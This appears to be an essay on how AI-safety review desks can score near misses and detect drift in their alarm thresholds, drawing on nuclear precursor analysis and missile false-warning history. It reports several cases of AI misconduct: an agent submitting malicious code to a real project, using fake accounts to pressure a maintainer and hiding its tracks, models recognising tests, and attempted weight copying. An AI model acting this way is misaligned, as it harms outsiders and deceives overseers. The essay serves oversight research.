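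A calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose someone thinks that dangerous situations arise either once a year or once a century, and that safeguards stop either 50% or 99% of them, with all four combinations equally likely. In the first year, one dangerous situation arises and the safeguards stop it.

| | Before the near miss | After, if she counts only the success | After, if she counts everything |
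|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations expected per year | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| Disasters expected per year | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

She is right to trust the safeguards more, but she has also learned that dangerous situations are probably common, and this outweighs the evidence that the safeguards work. With other starting beliefs, a near miss could lower the estimate. If she had already known that dangerous situations arise every year, she would have learned only about the safeguards.

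People tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one and clearly better than the failed one, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In a further experiment, everyone saw data on how often a hazard caused failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks. Its members felt safer at the same probability of failure, without necessarily thinking that probability was lower.

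The way a near miss is described seems to strongly affect how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people prepared less for hazards such as hurricanes after a near miss that they saw as a disaster that did not occur. They took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. At the review desk, a file that ends with "no harm resulted" encourages reviewers to count the event as a correct rejection and raise their criterion. A file that describes what prevented the harm, and how easily that could have failed, might have the opposite effect. Because the wording can change the criterion, the desk would still need some measure of how close the event came to causing harm.

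### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a measure. It started its precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program mainly aimed to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants over a period of time.

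The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events. Each year, a contractor reviews roughly 100 to 200 of these reports in full against a list of criteria, such as the loss of a safety system, and drops about 85% of them. Analysts study the rest. For events that still look serious, they adjust the plant's risk model, which includes equipment failure probabilities and crew actions, to match what went wrong. The model then gives the probability that such an event would end in core damage.

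Analysts treat failures and successes differently. If they put everything that happened into the model, the answer would always be zero, since the core survived. They therefore treat the observed failures as certain but leave the things that went right to chance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water. The emergency supply fails 1 time in 1,000, the crew then fails to restore it 1 time in 5, and the last form of backup cooling fails 1 time in 20. The chance of core damage is

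1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000

If the emergency supply really did fail that day, the first factor becomes 1, and the chance rises to 1 in 100.

A real event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio received that score. On June 9, 1985, the reactor shut down after one of its two main feedwater pumps tripped while the other was unavailable. Operators then mistakenly cut off emergency feedwater to both steam generators, and a relief valve opened three times and failed to close properly. The operators blocked the valve, restored emergency feedwater by hand and brought the plant under control. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 100.

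Some faults come to light without an emergency. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Davis-Besse appears on the list again in 2002, when cracked nozzles, damage to the top of the reactor vessel and other defects raised the probability by 6 in 1,000. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, as important at 1 in 10,000 and as significant at 1 in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

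These scores are useful as feedback because they can be added up. Ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage count as a tenth of an accident. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives totals for 1969 to 2005. Of 63,005 events and conditions, 262 exceeded 1 in a million, 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000 and three exceeded 1 in 10. Adding the lowest possible score for every event implies 0.4 core-damage accidents over the period, and adding the highest implies 3.6. There was actually one, at Three Mile Island. The match is encouraging but loose, and the three worst events account for more than 80% of either total, so an error in any of them would change the answer considerably.

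An AI company could use the same sum to estimate its risk before any catastrophe has occurred. If it recorded ten near misses in a year and put the conditional probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 for each, its estimated risk would be about 0.1% a year. That estimate would be far more precise than one based on ten years without a catastrophe, but the company would need a defensible way to arrive at the 1 in 10,000 figure.

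### The July incident as a near miss

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s July incident is a good case to try because the institute published so much about it. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when publicly challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. The data transfers that exposed the agents had gone through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and only general security monitoring caught them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but judged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and depended on human vigilance.

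Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

To score this event the way the NRC would, analysts would treat the malicious submission as given and ask what stood between it and a catastrophe:

| What would have to happen next | Where a probability could come from |
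|---|---|
| The agent keeps attacking after learning that its target is a real person | Replays of the incident |
| A maintainer accepts the malicious code | Records of past attacks on software projects |
| The code reaches many systems before anyone removes it | The same records |
| An agent uses that access in a way that ends in catastrophe | Nothing so far |

In the institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's progress from just before it submitted the code and let the model continue from there with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate under those conditions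 was at least about 88%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This is useful for scoring the near miss. The replays give little reason to think that the agent would have stopped by itself once it understood the situation. When the researchers separately questioned Mythos 5 about the same situations in which it attacked, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. So the maintainer's refusal was probably an important barrier, and analysts should not count the agent's own judgment as a second one.

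The last row of the table makes the calculation unreliable. The agent was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, so if the code had gone through, the agent might have captured its flag and finished. Mass deaths would require further steps that nobody has observed. If one analyst puts the last probability at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, their scores for the incident differ by a factor of 10,000. If a desk with a d' of 2 based its risk estimate on this event alone, that difference would move its best criterion by 4.6 standard deviations.

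Estimating risk is easier for nuclear analysts because they know what core damage is and roughly how a plant gets there, and they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI agent, unlike a valve, may also look for a way around the other safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and examined why they stopped short of attacking outsiders. Some models, such as Opus 5, mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email account. The two outcomes look the same in a log, but the second is much closer to a near miss because a more capable model might have overcome the obstacle. For the same reason, a failure probability measured on this year's agents could be far too low for next year's.

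Even an incomplete score is useful. People who agree about everything except the last step could see that they disagree only there, and the desk would have a reason to rank the July incident above an event that had several working barriers left. But the sum of the scores would measure the risk of serious incidents much better than the risk of catastrophe.

### When the model recognizes the test

The simulated exercises used invented scenarios, as planted reports do, but they tested how a model behaves, while a planted report tests the reviewers who read about an agent's misbehavior. A planted report fails if the reviewers realize it was planted, and a staged test like these exercises may fail if the model realizes the situation is invented. A desk can largely keep reviewers from recognizing planted reports, but it is getting harder to keep models from recognizing staged tests.

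In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, because the later models considered in their reasoning much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

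A model's attack rate in tests can fall because it recognizes more of them, even if its conduct outside tests stays the same. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. It will attack in 6% of tests if it recognizes 90% of them, and in 0.6% if it recognizes 99%. To explain the whole fall to 0.3%, the later model would have to recognize 99.5% of tests, so recognition may not be the only cause. The test results don't show how much of the fall it explains.

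Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. They cite an OpenAI figure that models indicate they think they are in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work is genuine.

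This matters for a desk that wants to use transcripts from staged tests as planted reports, which would be an easy source of realistic material. If most of those transcripts contained remarks about simulations, reviewers could learn to spot planted reports by those remarks. They might then take such a remark in a real report as a sign that the report was planted, and give it too little thought. The desk would have to plant reports both with and without such remarks, and keep real reports that contain them in the queue.

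More realistic tests would help, and AISI has built a testing setup that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. But the later models were better at recognizing tests, which suggests that testers will have to keep making them more realistic. A low rate of misbehavior cannot show that the models mistook a test for real work.

### Dangers that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to all these substitutes is that they resemble dangers people already know. People can only plant reports of dangers they have imagined, and they only score near misses that look alarming. The first signs of the catastrophe that the desk exists to prevent may not resemble either kind of case.

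Suppose that a new kind of dangerous report scores only 0.5 on average, because reviewers have never learned what makes it dangerous. With the criterion at 1, they would miss 69% of such reports. They would still miss only 16% of the planted reports, so the desk would have no sign of trouble. Planting more reports of the familiar kind would help only by lowering the criterion for all reports. To miss no more than 16% of the new kind, the criterion would have to fall to −0.5, and 69% of harmless reports would then set off the alarm.

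The best reply is that even to cause an unprecedented catastrophe, an AI system would probably have to do some things that agents have already done, such as leaving its permitted scope, deceiving people or hiding its tracks. The NRC's method relies on a similar idea. Many different reactor accidents would involve a loss of cooling or power, so its analysts don't wait for a repeat of Three Mile Island. One criterion on the screening list also covers any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

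This is a good answer to the claim that the substitutes are useless, but it assumes that the early steps will be visible and that reviewers will see their importance. A desk could test part of that assumption once a year by asking outsiders to invent a kind of dangerous report that its reviewers have never met, and planting those reports alongside the familiar ones. If reviewers missed 16% of the familiar reports and 50% of the new ones, the new kind would be scoring about 1 on average instead of 2. To bring the miss rate for the new kind back to 16%, the desk would have to lower its criterion to 0, which would cause false alarms on half of the harmless reports. The outsiders can invent only what people can imagine, so the test would probably overstate how well prepared the reviewers are.

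## Holding the criterion and telling drift from justified change

Once a review desk has chosen a criterion, managers whose products are delayed will ask for a higher one, and others will ask for a lower one after an embarrassing incident. Some of these requests will be justified, because risks and the consequences of mistakes do change. The desk therefore has to check whether its criterion has moved and, if so, whether the move was justified.

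### Complaints push thresholds around

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued in 1996 that public thresholds move in cycles. For example, if police may search people on little suspicion, they search many innocent people, and civil-liberties groups protest until officials raise the threshold. More guilty people then go free, other citizens protest about crime, and officials lower it again. No threshold avoids both errors when the evidence is imperfect, so Hammond expected the swings to continue.

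Weaver and Richardson, in *Threshold Setting and the Cycling of a Decision Threshold*, turned this argument into a simulation and found that it needs an extra ingredient. In their model, police consider searching 100 people a year, half of them guilty. Each of two groups tolerates five errors a year of the kind it cares about and protests more as errors exceed that number. Officials respond to the difference:

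yearly change in threshold = 0.005 × (protests about innocent people searched − protests about guilty people overlooked)

When the researchers moved the threshold away from its resting point, it returned without cycling. It settled where the two errors were equally common, at about 15 a year each.

Swings appeared only when the researchers added memory or delay to the model. In one version, people took 20 years to forget old cases and gave them nine times the weight of current ones. In another, officials' decisions took many years to change what police did. Both versions produced swings that gradually died out, though Weaver and Richardson suggest random errors could keep setting off new ones. The swings disappeared in another version, where people could leave their group after seeing the other kind of error. The researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily, so the model shows what could make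 a threshold cycle but not whether any real threshold does.

### Victims who don't exist yet

The threshold settles in this model because people complain when they are harmed by either a missed case or a false alarm. Nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe, so nobody can complain that a desk missed one. But people affected by false alarms, such as customers and product teams, can already complain and know whom to contact.

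Without the second group, the threshold is under pressure in only one direction. Suppose only the civil-liberties group protests, and it stops once police search no more than five innocent people a year. The number of guilty people overlooked would then rise from about 15 a year to about 29.

The invented review desk would fare worse. With a d' of 2 and 1,000 reports a year, 10 of them dangerous, a criterion of 1 produces 157 false alarms a year. If the company tolerates one false alarm a month, the pressure to raise the criterion will continue until it reaches 2.25, where the desk misses six of the ten dangerous reports. The criterion then stops rising, whereas it would keep rising for a reviewer who learns only from false alarms. But people's tolerance for false alarms determines where it stops, and the harm from a miss has no effect.

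Smaller incidents can create a temporary group that pushes for a lower criterion, as the Hugging Face breach did in Congress. A desk that responded only to complaints might lower its criterion after each publicized incident and let it gradually rise again between incidents. One remedy is to appoint an advocate for the people a miss would harm, with the power to block any increase that lacks a written reason. The power to block would matter more than the right to argue, because the advocate could cite only calculations and no complaints.

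### Scoring the same cases again

Reviewers' criteria drift in response to the cases they have seen recently, as well as to complaints, and reviewers may not notice. Nobody can detect this drift from the number of alarms each month, because that number also depends on which cases arrived that month.

A fixed set of past cases removes that problem. The desk picks a few hundred old reports, records how reviewers first judged them, and has reviewers judge them again every few months without telling them which reports are from the set. Any change in the share that set off the alarm must come from the reviewers or from chance.

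Suppose that reviewers raise the alarm on 30% of 200 such cases in January and on 20% in July. If the scores in the set are roughly normal, a criterion that 30% of them exceed lies 0.52 standard deviations above their average, and one that 20% exceed lies 0.84 above it. The criterion has risen by 0.32. To see how much of this could be chance, let q be the share of alarms, n the number of cases and h the height of the standard bell curve at the criterion. The standard error of each estimate is

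√(q × (1 − q) / n) / h

This gives standard errors of 0.093 for January and 0.101 for July. If the two scorings are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.093² + 0.101²), or about 0.14. The shift is 2.3 times this standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.59.

The two scorings cover the same reports, so they aren't independent, which usually makes a real change easier to detect. Suppose the number of alarms fell from 60 to 40. If reviewers dropped 25 alarms and added 5, only 30 judgments changed, and the net loss of 20 is about 3.7 times the difference chance would typically produce (√30, or 5.5). If they dropped 45 and added 25, 70 judgments changed, and the same net loss is only 2.4 times the typical chance difference. The desk should therefore keep each judgment, not just the totals.

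It should also compare every round with the first. If the criterion rises by 0.1 every six months, no round will differ noticeably from the one before, but after two years the shift will be 0.4, which a comparison with the first round would probably catch.

Old cases have to be hard to recognize, so staff could mix a few into each day's queue with the dates and model names removed. Scoring them all in one sitting would be easier, but the reviewers might adjust their criterion to that batch, and the desk would then be measuring that adjusted criterion instead of the one they use day to day. Cases that have become famous have to be removed from the set, since everyone knows how they ended.

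### A higher criterion or poorer judgment

If the number of alarms falls, reviewers may have raised their criterion, or they may have become worse at recognizing danger, perhaps because experienced staff left. These two causes call for different remedies, and the desk can tell them apart if it knows the correct answers for the old cases.

Suppose that investigators have confirmed 40 of the 200 reports as serious incidents and 160 as harmless. Write z(x) for the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share x of a normal distribution lies. Then

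c = −z(false-alarm rate)

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here are two ways in which the alarms could have fallen from 60 to 40:

| | Hits out of 40 | False alarms out of 160 | Criterion | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 34 | 26 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| July, criterion rose | 28 | 12 | 1.44 | 2.0 |
| July, sensitivity fell | 14 | 26 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

In the second row, hits and false alarms both fell, and reviewers can correct this by lowering their criterion. In the third row, only the hits fell. Lowering the criterion would recover some of them but would add many false alarms, so training or better evidence is the real remedy. (The rise in the second row is 0.46, not 0.32, because the mixed set is more spread out than the harmless cases alone, and the criterion uses the latter as its unit.)

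With only 40 serious incidents, the estimate of d' has a standard error of about 0.25 in each round, so the desk would notice a collapse like the one in the third row but could easily overlook a decline from 2.0 to 1.7.

### Which changes count as justified

A criterion that has moved hasn't necessarily drifted. The formula for the best criterion contains a probability, two costs and d', so a justified change has to come through one of these. Before seeing the results of a re-scoring, the desk should write down which of them changed since the last one, by how much, and what the evidence is. It can then work out the shift each change warrants. These figures start from a d' of 2 and a best criterion of 1:

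| Written reason | Justified shift |
|---|---|
| Dangerous reports have become half as common | +0.35 |
| A false alarm does 20% more harm | +0.09 |
| An alarm now prevents twice as much harm | −0.35 |
| Better logs have raised d' from 2 to 2.5 | +0.25 |
| Another year has passed without a catastrophe | less than +0.01 |

Drift is any change in the criterion that the written reasons don't explain. Suppose the criterion rose by 0.46 and the only reason on file is that false alarms now do 20% more harm. That reason justifies a rise of 0.09. The remaining 0.37 is unexplained, and it is about twice the standard error of the desk's estimate from the harmless cases. The desk should lower its criterion by about 0.37 and look for the cause of the drift.

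The test is easy to cheat. Published forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than ten, so anyone who wants a higher criterion can find a forecaster whose numbers support it. Switching forecasters therefore shouldn't count as a justification unless new evidence shows that the old one was wrong. Timing also matters, because people who already know that the criterion rose by 0.46 will probably find reasons to justify a rise of that size.

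A criterion can also fail this test by staying the same when it should change. If agents gain access to more dangerous tools, and an alarm now prevents ten times as much harm, the criterion should fall by 1.15. Reviewers who kept it at 1 would be perfectly consistent on the old cases but would be using the wrong criterion.

### The same score from a new model

Telling drift from justified change is much harder with a new generation of models, because the same behavior may indicate a different level of danger. If a weak agent tries to get into a restricted part of a network and gives up, it probably couldn't get in, but a strong agent that does the same may have decided to wait. Reviewers who give both incidents the same score are being consistent, even though the incidents may not be equally dangerous.

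A new model can raise or lower the best criterion. If the model is busier and all its reports score 0.5 higher, the criterion should also rise by 0.5, to 1.5. If the desk stayed at 1, its false-alarm rate would rise from 16% to 31%. If the model instead hides its misbehavior better, so that dangerous reports average 1.5 rather than 2, the best criterion falls to 0.75. A desk that stayed at 1 would then miss 31% of dangerous reports, compared with 23% at 0.75.

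The desk can raise the alarm at a fixed probability of danger. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is 1%. The desk has to work out the corresponding score again for each model.

That takes examples of harmless and dangerous reports about the new model, and none exist on the day of its release. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare this year's test with last year's, so they put some of the same questions in both. A desk could put the old and new models through the same exercises and have the same reviewers score both sets of reports blind. This would show whether the new model's reports score higher or lower, but the desk would still have to investigate enough of them to learn which were dangerous. The fixed set of old cases can't help because it tests the reviewers and contains nothing about the new model.

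### Decades of false missile warnings

The US military has had this problem since about 1960. Its officers watch for a nuclear missile attack that has never come, so they have a long record of false alarms but no hits or misses. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) recounts that a radar in Greenland reported an attack in 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon.

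Officers used several levels of alarm, each with a higher criterion. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, two senators' report on the system, give the numbers:

| Conference | Who joins | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
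| Threat assessment | Senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

On November 9, 1979, simulated attack data from a software test appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs the warning system. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president aboard. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip at NORAD began to malfunction, replacing zeros with 2s in messages to other command posts. On June 3, displays at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane in the Pacific took off.

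By accident, the chip had officers score nearly the same case three times. On May 28 the false display lasted six seconds, and nobody acted. After the alarm on June 3, the fault came back on June 6. Bomber crews started their engines again, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, officers contained the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference, although the data were almost identical to those of June 3. (Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office or GAO, later listed June 6 among the threat assessment conferences, which conflicts with this memo.)

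A higher criterion for the display was justified because officers had learned between the two alerts that NORAD's equipment could produce such a display by itself, which made it much weaker evidence of an attack. Without that context, the weaker response could look like drift, since the data were nearly identical and only three days had passed. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown recognized the danger of raising the criterion too far, telling President Carter that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one.

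The bombers had a much lower criterion. Until the 1960s the Air Force had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. Better warning allowed it to keep them on the ground, but they then had only minutes to escape. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that crews therefore had to respond to any warning, however unlikely. Starting an engine takes little effort and is easy to reverse, while a miss could have destroyed the bombers on the runway. The Strategic Air Command would have been the first victim of a miss, and it already existed and could argue for its interests. An AI review desk has no comparable potential victim to argue on its behalf.

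### What changed after 1980

The visible errors led to funding and attention, much as Hammond would have predicted. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November alert. Before the alert, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds. Afterward it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Engineers also changed the routine test messages so they no longer looked like attack reports with the numbers set to zero, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to others.

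One change directly affected the alarm standard. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the data sent to him directly by the satellites and radars. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise told commanders in June not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless the sensors confirmed them.

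This raised the criterion for a warning from NORAD alone, but it mostly improved sensitivity. NORAD's numbers came from the sensors, so a real attack should have shown up on both displays, while a bad chip would show up on only one. Checking both removes many false alarms and adds few misses. It also takes time, which matters when missiles from a nearby submarine may arrive within minutes. Hart and Goldwater also worried about a real attack that follows a burst of stray data, while officers are still looking for the fault. The new rule could make that case worse.

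GAO (1985) told Congress that false alarms had continued even though NORAD had dealt with the problems that caused the earlier ones.

It is hard to say whether the standard drifted over the longer run. There were 78 evaluations of possible threats in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 alone, which might suggest that officers had become jumpier. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives three other explanations for the apparent rise in alarms around that time: more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and the Joint Chiefs' revised criteria for calling a conference. Because all three changed at once and there was no fixed set of cases, nobody can recover the officers' criterion from the counts.

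Later political changes did justify a shift. Blair (2007), a former missile launch officer and prominent critic of US nuclear policy, wrote that Russia's warning system had decayed and become more prone to false alarms than during the Cold War. Yet he thought that both countries normally ran a somewhat lower risk of launching on a false warning, because relations had improved and officers were readier to discount what their screens showed. Under the formula, officers should be more skeptical of warnings when an attack becomes less likely, but they would have to become less skeptical again if relations got worse.

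The evidence of drift is stronger for the criterion for launching missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Blair argued that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened after war plans in the late 1970s included an option to launch while under attack. Critics in the early 1980s saw hints that such an option had become part of Pentagon policy, and the Minuteman missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended (National Security Archive, 2019). If an attack had become much less likely, the case for being able to launch within minutes had weakened too. But the plans are largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials had other reasons.

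*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a more recent standard that was set deliberately, in the US Strategic Command's written rules for missile warning as of 2011. According to the rules, the rate of false reports can be adjusted but can never reach zero. Commanders accept more false reports in return for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at troops overseas. Warning of an attack on the United States has to be unambiguous, because a false report could start a nuclear war. The rules give this difference in consequences as the reason for the two standards.

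### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI developers have also written thresholds in advance. Most concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. In 2025 and 2026, companies repeatedly revised the documents that contain these thresholds, and some of the revisions fail the test for justified change.

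In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, choosing to handle it through other policies. That September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list of severe risks. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so new evidence is unlikely to explain both decisions.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The formula gives this some support, because a miss matters less when an equally dangerous model is already on sale and a halt would prevent less harm. If a halt would prevent half as much harm, a desk with a d' of 2 may raise its criterion by 0.35. But every developer can reason this way about the others, so all their criteria could rise together.

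Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so. This was a low criterion, which is appropriate when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Eight days earlier, however, the company had narrowed the security standard that the alarm would trigger, without changing the criterion for the alarm, so that the standard no longer covered some kinds of insider.

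In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that a pause by one company would do little while others continued, and that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first reason affects how much harm a miss does, so it could justify some increase in the criterion. The second does not by itself justify fewer alarms, because weaker evidence lowers d', and when misses are much worse than false alarms, a lower d' can call for more alarms.

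### Thresholds for reporting incidents

Governments have set thresholds for incidents as well as capabilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of its four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

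Only the fourth could serve as an early alarm, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the company, which can agree that its model deceived it and still conclude that the risk of catastrophe did not materially rise. The other three are easier to apply but mostly come too late to prevent the first disaster.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines by type of harm:

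| Incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row is the most useful for a review desk because a breach may come well before any deaths. The code also applies when a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. This is a criterion for evidence, but neither the code nor the California law quantifies it.

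### Agreeing beforehand what counts as an alarm

Some people in AI safety want to go further and agree on a list of events that should set off an alarm. The best-known objection to relying on such events comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, so anyone can dismiss the event as a minor bug. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot therefore haven't said what would convince them. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were so clumsy that people found them funny, but early signs of a real danger may well look clumsy too.

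The objection is right about events that people interpret afterward. A list written in advance can partly answer it, because people have to argue about what counts before they know which side the next event will support. But the entries have to describe something a stranger could check. One popular candidate is a model caught trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems. In late 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes tried to do this when researchers gave it an easy opportunity in an artificial setup. Few people treated this as the alarm they had been waiting for. An entry that specified whether artificial setups and failed attempts count would have settled whether it was one.

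A good list also includes the size of the response. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI skeptics and people worried about AI which future events would change their minds. The most informative event was an evaluation group finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics expected this finding to raise their probability of an AI catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. If a desk with a d' of 2 used their estimates, this tenfold rise in the base rate would justify lowering its criterion by about 1.15. If the event happened and the skeptics stayed at 0.1%, they would have to explain what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

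Before adopting an entry, a desk should try it on old records. The entry "An agent moves through a network by a route that nobody gave it" would have applied to the activity that OpenAI's staff saw on June 27, 2026, when they decided not to stop the evaluation. With hindsight, anyone can write an entry that catches a famous incident, so the desk also needs to know how many of the year's ordinary runs the entry would have stopped. If it goes off every day, people will complain and soon start making exceptions to it.
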